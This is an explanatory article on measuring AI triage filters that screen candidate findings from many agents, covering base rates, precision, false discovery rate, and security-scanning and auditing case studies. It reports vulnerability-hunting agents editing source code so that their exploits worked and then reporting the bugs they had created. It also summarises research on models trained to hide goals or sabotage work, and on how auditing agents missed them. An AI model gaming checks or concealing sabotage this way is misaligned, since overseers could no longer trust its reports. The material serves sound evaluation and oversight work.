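# Calibrating AI triage filters when many agents generate candidate findings

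## What is a pipeline in which many agents propose findings and a model filters them?

An AI triage filter is a model, or a set of models, that sorts the findings of other AI systems before a person looks at them. Those systems are agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a compiler or a database search. An organisation can run hundreds of agents at once, and any of them may report a flaw in a program, a worrying behaviour in another AI model, or an enzyme that nobody has described. Many of these findings are wrong, and there are far more of them than the organisation's staff could check. The filter passes some to people and discards the rest. Setting and testing the filter means deciding how much evidence a finding needs to pass, and measuring how often the filter passes wrong findings or discards correct ones.

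Some of the fullest public accounts come from software security, where human attention is already scarce. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a programme in which about fifty partner organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from the following month, also covers the company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. In that scan, the model reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security experts, most of them from outside firms, had by then checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587, or 90.6%. Developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, partly because the usual 90-day disclosure period had just begun. Some developers had asked the company to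 send its reports more slowly.

### Cloudflare's pipeline, stage by stage

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of internet applications, was one of the partners. It described its pipeline in two posts, Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) in May and Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) in June. (A harness is the ordinary software around the models that hands out tasks, stores results and restarts what has crashed.)

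In the first step, reconnaissance, agents read a code repository and write a document describing how the program is built, where outside input enters it and which parts trust which others. They then use the document to draw up a queue of narrow tasks, each pairing one class of attack with one place to look. For example, a task might be to search a particular function for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's input run as a command.

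Cloudflare adopted narrow tasks after its first attempt failed. It had pointed a general coding agent at a repository and asked it for vulnerabilities. On a repository of a hundred thousand lines, one session usefully covered perhaps a tenth of a percent of the code before filling the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Many small tasks in parallel covered far more. About fifty "hunter" agents now typically run at the same time, and they can compile and run test programs as well as read code. Cloudflare tunes them to over-report so that they miss less, but this adds noise. Models asked for bugs tend to report some even when the code has none, and somebody has to take the time to dismiss each speculative report.

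Filtering begins with validation, in which ordinary code first confirms that the files a hunter cites exist and that its test and proposed patch are at least well formed. A separate agent, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding. Hunters have edited the source code until their own exploit worked and then reported the bug they had created, so Cloudflare now requires every confirmed finding to come with a test that runs against the original code.

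The surviving findings go into a second system, which also takes in findings from another harness. There, agents merge duplicates, which is hard because two reports that share no wording may describe the same root cause. Having a model compare every finding with every other would cost far too much, so plain code first narrows each comparison to a short list. Another agent then judges whether the flaw still exists in the current code and whether an attacker could reach it in the live service. The remaining findings go to the engineering teams, and a person must review any automatic repair before it takes effect.

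The discovery half runs on one model and this second half on another, which Cloudflare describes as an unbiased third party. The company has not shown this, since it gives no figure for how often the two models make the same mistake.

By mid-June 2026 the hunters had produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from the other harness brought the total to 13,841. Agents removed 5,442 as duplicates and set aside 1,154 as misfiled or low-risk, which left 7,245 for the engineering teams. Not all of the roughly 8,700 candidates that failed validation were false. Some were duplicates, some belonged elsewhere, and some looked plausible but needed a person to reproduce them.

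Code review, automated science and audits of AI models have the same structure. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes agents that search a proposed code change for bugs in parallel, verify what they find and rank it for engineers, who still decide whether to approve the change. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new enzyme systems in which one agent ran each task and a second reviewed it. Over 949 sessions, the agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. The auditing agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also leave people many transcripts to review.

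### Candidates, real findings and the four outcomes

A *candidate* is a claim that an agent has proposed and nobody has yet checked. The *filter* is the model or set of models that passes candidates on to people or discards them. In Cloudflare's case, it is the validator and the later judging agents together. A *real finding* is a candidate confirmed by the *ground truth*, which here means the best check available.

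The best check varies by field. For a software flaw, it may be a security expert reproducing the problem. For a claim in biology, it is usually an experiment. Researchers who audit AI models can implant a bad behaviour in a test model themselves, so they know the answer in advance. None of these checks is perfect. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working demonstration as fake, so it mislabels any real flaw that no agent manages to demonstrate.

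The model's accuracy also depends on which claim is being checked. Experts checked 1,752 vulnerabilities for Anthropic that had been rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were genuine flaws, but only 62.4% were as serious as the rating implied.

Once the claim and the check are fixed, every candidate is either real or false, and the filter either passes or discards it, which gives four possible outcomes. As an invented example, suppose a batch has 10,000 candidates, of which 500 are real, and the filter passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones.

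| | Passed to people | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 450 (hits) | 50 (misses) | 500 |
| False | 950 (false alarms) | 8,550 (correct rejections) | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Most of the vocabulary for judging a filter consists of one number in this table divided by another.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all candidates that are real | 500 / 10,000 = 5% |
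| Hit rate (also recall, or true positive rate) | Share of real candidates that the filter passes | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| Miss rate | Share of real candidates that the filter discards | 50 / 500 = 10% |
| False-alarm rate (also false positive rate) | Share of false candidates that the filter passes | 950 / 9,500 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of passed candidates that are real | 450 / 1,400 = 32% |
| False omission rate | Share of discarded candidates that are real | 50 / 8,600 = 0.58% |

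The false-alarm rate is the share of false candidates that pass the filter, here 950 of 9,500, or 10%. It is easily confused with the share of passed candidates that are false, here 950 of 1,400, or 68%. The miss rate and the false omission rate are also easily confused. A manager who hears that only 0.58% of the discards are real may conclude that the filter loses almost no real findings, when it loses one in ten.

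The filter in the example cuts the number of reports that reviewers must read from 10,000 to 1,400 and raises the share that are real from one in twenty to about one in three. That helps them a lot, but about two thirds of their checks will still go to false leads, and they will never see 50 of the real findings.

### Why misses stay invisible

People check passed findings as part of their normal work. An engineer who receives a bug report tries to reproduce the bug, and these checks supply the counts of real and false findings in the left-hand column of the table. Nobody has a similar reason to open a discarded candidate, so we know the total for the right-hand column but not how many of those candidates were real.

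Suppose the staff in the example check all 1,400 passed candidates and confirm 450. They now know the precision exactly but not the hit rate, because their records don't show how many real findings are among the 8,600 discards. If there are 50, the filter caught 90% of the real findings, but if there are 2,000, it caught only 18%.

Published figures about such pipelines mostly measure precision, not how many real bugs the filter discards. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its code-review findings as incorrect. Assuming engineers mark the errors they notice, this is good evidence that the tool seldom wastes their time, but it doesn't show how many bugs the agents found and the verification step threw away. The 90.6% from the open-source scan is also a precision figure, and it covers only reports that the model rated as serious and somebody had checked.

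Cloudflare acknowledges this gap and gives no miss rate, explaining that nobody has a list of every real bug in a codebase. It checks whether repeated runs find new bugs, and they do. In its early single-session version, one run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together. Repeated runs mainly reveal bugs that the search missed. They may not reveal a real bug that a hunter reported and the validator wrongly rejected, because the validator may reject it again on the next run.

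### Two older bodies of method

Two fields have worked out much of the theory a filter needs to decide which faint indications to act on. One is signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) considers an observer who watches a fluctuating voltage for a while and must say whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied their ideas to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, and John Swets and David Green developed them into a general theory of how people detect faint sounds and other stimuli. The theory was an established part of psychology by the 1960s.

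Its main contribution is to separate *sensitivity*, how well an observer tells signal from noise, from the *criterion*, the amount of evidence at which the observer switches from no to yes. A simple count of right answers mixes the two together. Someone who reports hearing a faint tone more often than before may have sharper ears, which is higher sensitivity, or may just have become readier to say yes, which is a lower criterion. Improving a filter's sensitivity requires a better model or better information, while moving its criterion requires only a change of setting and always trades one kind of error for the other.

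Cloudflare's figures show why the distinction is useful. Its validator went from rejecting 40% of candidates to rejecting 11%. The company credits better background documents from the reconnaissance stage, which it says improved the hunters' reports. That may well be right, but a more lenient validator would have produced the same fall, so the rejection rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

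The other set of methods comes from statistics. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, wrote for researchers who test many hypotheses at once. At the time, these researchers usually limited the chance of making even one false claim in the whole set of tests. With many tests, that limit is so strict that researchers lose a good part of their real discoveries. The paper proposed limiting the *false discovery rate* (FDR) instead, which is the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. One of its examples is a laboratory that screens chemicals for possible drugs. The laboratory wants as many leads as it can get and can tolerate some bad ones, but too many bad ones would swamp the confirmatory tests that follow. A team with a queue of agent reports is in much the same position.

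The "expected" false share is the average over many batches, counting a batch from which nothing passes as zero. A useful rule can cap this average but not the share in every batch, because passing even one candidate from a batch with no real findings makes that batch's false share 100%. In the running example the false share is 68%. A team that wanted an average of, say, 10% would need a rule that passes fewer candidates or a filter that better separates real findings from false ones.

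Signal detection theory uses the rows of the table to calculate the shares of real and false candidates that pass. False discovery rate methods use the "passed" column. Neither supplies the missing information about discarded candidates. A filter that passes nothing has a false discovery rate of zero but misses every real finding, and computing a hit rate requires some candidates whose truth is known independently of the filter's verdict.

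## How does the rarity of real findings limit what a filter can do?

The filter in the running example passes nine in ten real candidates and one in ten false ones, yet two thirds of what it sends to people is false. The batch holds nineteen false candidates for every real one, so a tenth of the false candidates is still more than nine tenths of the real ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the exact relation and is simplest when written with odds. The odds that a candidate is real are the number of real candidates divided by the number of false ones, so a base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19.

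### From base rate to precision

Call the base rate b, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, and take a batch of N candidates. It contains N × b real candidates, of which the filter passes N × b × h. It also contains N × (1 − b) false ones, of which the filter passes N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the real passes by the false passes removes N and leaves

odds that a passed candidate is real = b / (1 − b) × h / f

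In the example, the odds that a passing candidate is real are 1/19 × 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 19, which matches the 450 real and 950 false candidates that pass. Precision is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 9/28, or 32%.

The starting odds that a finding is real, b / (1 − b), depend only on the batch. The filter affects the result only through its likelihood ratio, h / f. That ratio is 9 for this filter, so a pass multiplies any starting odds by nine, and very low odds remain low. In the table, the filter stays the same and only the batch changes.

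| Base rate | Real candidates in 10,000 | Real ones passed | False ones passed | Precision | Checks per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% | 3.1 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 995 | 4.3% | 23 |

The last column can be converted into hours. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, quoted in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, said one report can take two to eight hours of a maintainer's time (maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project). At that rate, each real finding takes 6 to 25 hours of checking with the filter when the base rate is 5%, and 46 to 185 hours when it is 0.5%. Without a filter, it would take 40 to 160 hours at a 5% base rate, so a tenfold drop in the base rate more than cancels the time the filter saves.

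### How low the false-alarm rate has to be

A team can also start from the share of false findings it is willing to tolerate, q, and solve for the false-alarm rate:

f = h × b / (1 − b) × q / (1 − q)

If the team wants no more than 10% of the passed candidates to be false and the hit rate stays at 90%, the false-alarm rate can be at most a tenth of the ratio of real to false candidates. At a base rate of 50%, that limit is 10%, which the example filter already meets. At 5%, it is about 0.53%, or 50 false alarms among 9,500 false candidates. At 0.5%, it is about 0.05%, or five among 9,950. To meet that last limit, the example filter would have to cut its false-alarm rate by a factor of roughly 200 while keeping every hit. If the team does this by requiring more evidence before a candidate passes, the hit rate will fall too, which lowers the limit further.

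Catching more of the real findings does little for precision when they are rare. At a base rate of 5%, a filter with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 32%. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase precision only to 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate instead would increase it to 49%. A 90% hit rate has little room to improve, but the false-alarm rate can in principle fall by a factor of ten or a hundred.

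It is also hard to confirm that a filter has reached such a low rate. On a test set with 300 false candidates, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would pass one or two, and a filter with a rate of 0.05% would usually pass none, so a tester could easily mistake one for the other. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, the tester would need to run about 6,000 known false candidates through the filter and see none pass. Those candidates should also resemble the ones the agents produce, since a filter can look excellent on false reports that are easy to reject.

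### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models, in intrusion detection, where software reads a system's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Axelsson's 2000 journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, seems to be the first full statement of the problem for automated alarms. An earlier version dates from May 1999, and Axelsson credits the underlying idea to work by Matthews from 1996 and 1997. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson opens with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

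Axelsson imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records, make 20 relevant records, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be true. With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, 58% of alarms are true at the same false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, which would be superb in most other settings, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Only about 2% of the alarms are then true, and Axelsson writes that at this point "no one will care less when the alarm goes off."

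That remark rests on an assumption about people, and Axelsson admits that no experiment had tested it for computer intrusions. He relies on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If triage works the same way, low precision wastes reviewers' time and may also lead them to read real reports carelessly, because they expect false ones. The whole pipeline would then have a lower hit rate than the filter alone.

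Axelsson also calculated the chance that there is no intrusion when there is no alarm, and found it close to 100% whatever the detection rate. The same is true of discarded candidates. At a base rate of 0.5%, 99.94% of the example filter's discards are false, but so are 99.5% of the discards from a filter that throws everything away. So when real findings are rare, the fact that nearly all of a filter's discards are false is no evidence that the filter is good.

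To deal with the low base rate, the later paper *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that wait before responding to an alarm. Hackers are so rare among users that, even with a good detection system, a user who triggers an alarm may be more likely to be innocent than guilty. Acting on every alarm is then expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless.

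### What Anthropic's 94.2% is a share of

Real findings are much more common among an agent's candidates than among raw log records, because the agent has already studied the code and chosen what to report. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software listed 37,966 candidates (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

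That percentage covers only the 6,376 candidates the firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the list. The real share of the whole list could be anywhere from 16%, if the other 31,590 candidates were all false, to 99%, if they were all real. Both extremes are very unlikely, but any estimate in between depends on how Anthropic chose candidates for review, and it gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws.

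By May, the dashboard showed that the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates and confirmed 90.8% of those. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported a caveat from Echo, a software supply-chain company, that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rate might describe only the best candidates.

The figures from that month support the first half of the caveat. In Anthropic's May report, reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. These made up roughly nine tenths of the candidates reviewed, although only about a quarter of all candidates had such a rating. Reviewers had looked at only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 candidates with lower ratings.

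It is less clear that the reviewed candidates were the best ones. Subtracting one set of May figures from the other suggests that about 140 of the 150 lower-rated candidates held up, a rate as good as for the serious ones. If the firms had started with the candidates that were easiest to confirm, their confirmation rate would probably have fallen as they worked through the list, but it rose to about 96% for the reviews between May and November. However, 150 chosen candidates are weak evidence about 17,000, and the list grew by almost 15,000 entries over those months. The unreviewed candidates could be about as good as the reviewed ones or much worse. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred would settle which is true.

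The May report did extrapolate, though within a narrower group. Of the serious ratings that had been reviewed, 62.4% held up. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 candidates rated serious and estimated nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This is safer than applying a rate from serious candidates to the entire list, because people had already checked 28% of the serious group. The estimate still depends on the checked candidates being typical of that group.

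Anthropic counts a finding as valid when an outside firm judges the bug to be real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because the affected code is not normally reachable. Anthropic warns that the firms can err in either direction, and it considers the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The 94.2% figure does not apply to most of those reports, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without the independent check. It notes that these may include false positives.

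Narrower claims have lower base rates, and fewer survive review. Help Net Security looked at 27 findings that had received an official vulnerability number. The model had rated eight of them critical, and one of those eight ratings held up after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments. In one case, the model described an attacker who could control other customers' workflows in Temporal Server. The maintainers rated the flaw low severity because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

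Like the other precision figures, the 94.2% doesn't measure missed flaws, because the dashboard starts with the candidates the models listed. A scan that listed only the most obvious tenth of the real flaws could score 94.2% or better.

### One program, several streams of reports

curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, makes a good comparison because the same small team has judged its security reports for years. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, publishes the counts. Between April 2019 and October 2024 the project paid rewards for vulnerabilities, a scheme known as a bug bounty. According to Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, it received 477 reports in that time. The team confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, about 15%, and found that another 92 described ordinary bugs.

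The rate then fell sharply. Stenberg (2025) reported in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were "AI slop", plausible-looking text with no substance. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026. In March it returned to HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, without offering money. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% of reports had been confirmed since then, and that reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, almost all of them now involving AI.

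These rates are all close to a base rate in the sense used here, because their denominator is every security report the project received, with no filter in front. They fell to a third and recovered within about two years, in one program with one team of judges. The counts cannot separate the possible causes of the recovery. The end of the rewards removed people's reason to gamble on a worthless report, but AI tools also improved over the same months and the project changed platforms twice.

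Specialists with strong models have also searched curl directly. In May 2026 the project received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a scan with Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Anthropic's May figures. After some hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). A month later, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and reported 22 issues, and the team treated one as a vulnerability (Stenberg's weekly letter, 12 June 2026).

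| Stream of reports to curl | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Share that are vulnerabilities | Share that are bugs of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, 2019–2024 | 477 | 73 | 92 | 15% | 35% |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 | 1 | not separated | 5% | not separated |

Five reports is a small sample, but chance alone is a poor explanation for the Mythos result. If each finding had a 90.6% chance of being valid, the rate reviewers measured elsewhere, fewer than one in a thousand scans with five findings would produce at most one valid finding.

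One likely reason is that most of the easy flaws in curl had already been fixed. Before the scan, other AI tools had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes over eight to ten months, on top of years of conventional testing. That left fewer real flaws to find, while the opportunities for a mistaken report remained. Stenberg similarly noted that the earlier tools had "many more and easier bugs to find."

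The measured share of real findings also depends on who judges them and what the judge counts as valid. The three false positives in the Mythos scan were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and an outside firm might have called some of them real. The curl team accepted 15% of the reports from the bounty years as vulnerabilities, but a reviewer who counted every real bug as valid would have reported 35%.

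Trail of Bits runs a larger programme across open-source projects, but the precision of its reports can't be calculated from its public counts. In late October 2026, it listed 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases. It labelled 1,357 of them "reported + confirmed", 213 as having a fix under way and 466 as having a fix merged into the project. These three groups add up to the full 2,036, which includes reports closed during triage. False reports have no separate group, so they must be counted within these three, and the 1,357, two thirds of the total, can't be taken as the confirmed share. The 466 merged fixes, 23% of the total, give a rough minimum for the share that maintainers thought worth acting on.

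### Carrying a precision figure to a new target

A precision figure thus applies only to one target, one stream of candidates and one standard of judgment. If the example filter had screened curl's inbox at the 5% base rate of early 2025, about 32% of what it passed would have been real. At the 15% base rate a year later, the share would have been 61%, so the unchanged filter would have seemed to improve greatly.

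That calculation assumes that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay constant as the base rate changes, but they may not. In 2024, Stenberg observed that bad reports were mostly harmless because the team could dismiss them in minutes, while long, well-argued false reports took up real time. A filter that reads reports probably has the same difficulty. As agents learn to write more convincing reports, the false-alarm rate can rise, which lowers precision even as a higher base rate raises it.

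A team with a new target is safest checking a random sample of the candidates before filtering. This gives a direct estimate of the base rate, and running the filter on the same sample gives a first estimate of its hit and false-alarm rates. Checking takes a fair amount of work, because even a sample of 400 leaves the base rate uncertain. If 20 of the 400 are real, the base rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 3.3% and 7.6%, which puts the example filter's precision between 23% and 43% even if its hit and false-alarm rates are known exactly. Once the team trusts its base rate, it can also correct the filter's scores for the new stream, provided that the real and the false candidates each still look much as they did before.

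## Does adding more agents produce more real findings or more false ones?

Adding agents produces more real findings and more false ones, but the real ones level off sooner because a program contains a limited number of flaws. Later agents increasingly report flaws that earlier agents have already found, while the number of possible mistakes isn't limited in the same way.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose a target contains T real findings. Each agent has the same chance q of finding any one of them, whatever the others do, and it also adds f false candidates that no other agent has reported. (N now counts agents, and q and f have different meanings from those in the previous section.) One agent misses a given finding with probability 1 − q, so all N agents miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. On average, the agents together produce

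distinct real findings = T × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

false candidates = N × f

The table uses T = 100, q = 0.1 and f = 20. The candidates then go through the example filter, which passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones.

| Agents | Real findings | False candidates | Real ones passed | False ones passed | Precision after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 65 | 200 | 59 | 20 | 75% |
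| 50 | 99 | 1,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The 47% precision is an average over all fifty agents, and the last ones add very few real findings. The fiftieth agent adds 20 false candidates and only 0.06 new real findings, or about one real finding for every 17 such agents. At that point, reviewers would do about 40 checks after the filter for each extra real finding. If a real finding is worth ten checks to the team, and running agents costs nothing, the team should stop at 36 agents. By then it will have found about 98 of the 100 real findings.

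### What q and f look like in practice

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Heelan (2025) describes running OpenAI's o3 100 times on about 3,300 lines of Linux file-sharing code containing a vulnerability he had found by hand. Eight runs found it, and the 100 runs produced 28 false reports, so q was about 0.08 and f about 0.28 per run. At those rates, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and fifty have a 98% chance.

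When Heelan gave the model about 12,000 lines instead, only one run in 100 found the known flaw. But the other runs included a report of a similar vulnerability he hadn't known about, with roughly one real report for every fifty false ones. The model is old now, and the exact values matter less than the eightfold fall in q, which came just from giving each run more code to read.

Assuming that every finding is equally easy to find overestimates how many real findings more agents will produce. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves the average problem in a mathematics test set 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in a second model gained 1.6 percentage points, rather than the 5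 predicted by treating the models' failures as independent, because the two tended to fail on the same problems.

The same problem would reduce the number of findings made by the fifty agents in the table. If half the findings have a q of 0.19 and the other half 0.01, the average is still 0.1, but fifty agents find about 70 of them instead of 99, and precision after the filter falls to 39%.

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, so assuming that every false candidate is new is too pessimistic. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time, 18 of which gave their branch of the code the same name. If agents also share their mistakes, the number of distinct false candidates levels off too. Suppose there are 400 possible mistakes and each agent has a 5% chance of making each one.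 One agent still produces 20 false candidates on average, but fifty agents produce only 369 distinct ones, and precision after the filter is 71%, compared with 47% if every false candidate were new.

To get that benefit, a team has to merge duplicates before filtering. If ten agents report the same false finding, and the filter has an independent 10% chance of passing each report, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Cloudflare merges duplicates only after validation, so its pipeline could have this problem.

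### Sending agents to different ground

Teams can also stop agents from repeating each other's work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked each agent to focus on a different file, partly so that they wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and the agents started with the highest-rated files. Cloudflare tells its hunting agents what earlier agents have covered. It also sends agents back to areas that were only lightly checked, because the model drifts towards kinds of attack that have already succeeded.

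Giving each agent a separate part of the code prevents duplicate findings, but no other agent can then catch a flaw that one misses. In the simple model, ten agents that each search everything find 65 of the 100 flaws. Ten agents that each search a separate tenth would need to find 65% of the flaws in their own part to do as well. Heelan's results suggest that narrower tasks raise q, though whether they raise it that far will depend on the code.

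Anthropic compared two ways of running agents on 15 open-source projects. In one, independent agents searched assigned parts of the code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. The independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens (units of text a model processes), and the coordinating group found 266 using 27 million. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new, so some of the vulnerabilities counted may be false.

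The coordinating group did better mainly because it had more code to search. About half of its findings lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look, and inside those directories the two methods found a similar number of vulnerabilities per token. The group kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, and it missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents had found, so more searching would probably have produced more real findings, at least on this target.

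### Anthropic's auditing agents

An alignment audit looks for hidden or unwanted behaviour in an AI model, and there may be only one important thing to find. In 2025 Anthropic tested three kinds of auditing agent on models in which researchers had implanted a known problem. The first, an investigator, had to discover a goal that a model had been trained to hide. It could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal workings. Under realistic conditions a single investigator succeeded 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel, with an outer agent combining their findings, raised the success rate to 42%.

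That is a large improvement, but four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time, and ten would do so 75% of the time. If Anthropic ran many more than four investigators, the improvement was smaller than independent attempts could have produced. The investigators may have fixated on the same wrong ideas, or the outer agent may have passed over correct answers.

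The second agent built tests for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third, a red-teaming agent, held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel without being told what to look for. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours by producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to review.

Anthropic notes that it developed the investigator on the same hidden-goal game it used for testing, which may have inflated the result. It also notes that implanted behaviours may not resemble those that arise naturally, and that the agents are imperfect stand-ins for human auditors because they lose track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, which allows broader tests.

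A later experiment showed how a real finding can get lost after an agent produces it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. The auditor lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

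A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours. The averages were less useful than usual because the harmless models in this experiment misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. But running more conversations would not have fixed this, because the existing set already included incriminating ones.

### Trying again until something passes

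A team can have one agent keep trying until a candidate passes the filter, instead of adding more agents. Some researchers hoped that enough tries would let weak models match strong ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this approach on programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using each task's ordinary tests as the filter and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth.

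One study found that repeated tries improve results only up to a limit. Another try gives the model another chance to pass the tests, but it doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Many weaker models, given any number of tries, could not match a single answer from GPT-4o, then a leading model. Models solved the easy tasks in the first few tries, and programs that passed later were more often wrong.

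If a wrong program that passes the tests does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing was free. If the relative harm was high enough, it was best not to try at all. In some model families, false passes rose much more slowly with the number of tries, so many more tries were worthwhile. These experiments covered only code and used tests that never rejected a correct program.

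Iyengar confirms the ceiling and gives an exact formula for it. Let s be the chance that one try passes the filter, and a the chance that it both passes and is correct. If the system picks at random among the answers that pass, then after N independent tries at one question

chance of ending with a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor, the chance that anything passes, approaches 1 as N grows, so the product approaches a / s, the filter's precision on this question. If one try in 100 is correct on a hard question, the example filter gives an a of 0.009, an s of 0.108 and a ceiling of 8.3%. A hundred tries will include a correct answer 63% of the time, but the system will pick a correct one only 8.3% of the time.

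A candidate that passes only after many failed tries deserves less trust than one that passes early. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many tries a model needed before an answer passed, then had human experts recheck the passing answers. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of tries, and language models acting as judges underestimated that share. Bayes' rule explains the rise, since repeated failure is evidence that correct answers to that problem are rare.

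A triage team can receive several findings from one piece of code, so it doesn't face quite the same limit. But an agent told to keep searching one function until something passes is in much the same position. A report from its thirtieth attempt deserves more suspicion than the same report from its first, but reviewers can't tell the two apart unless the pipeline records the number of attempts.

The ceiling disappears if the check never passes a false candidate. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory access while a program runs. They found no false positives in several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg, and all 112 bugs that an earlier model had found with it in Firefox were real. With such a check, extra attempts use more computing power but don't fill the queue with false reports. They may still fill it with trivial bugs, so a final agent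 had to judge whether each bug was interesting.

Replacing the agents with better ones can also change the filter's false-alarm rate. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for a weak model to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false positives, but they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Both findings can be true. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's two rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to catch, so a team should measure the false-alarm rate again whenever it changes the agents.

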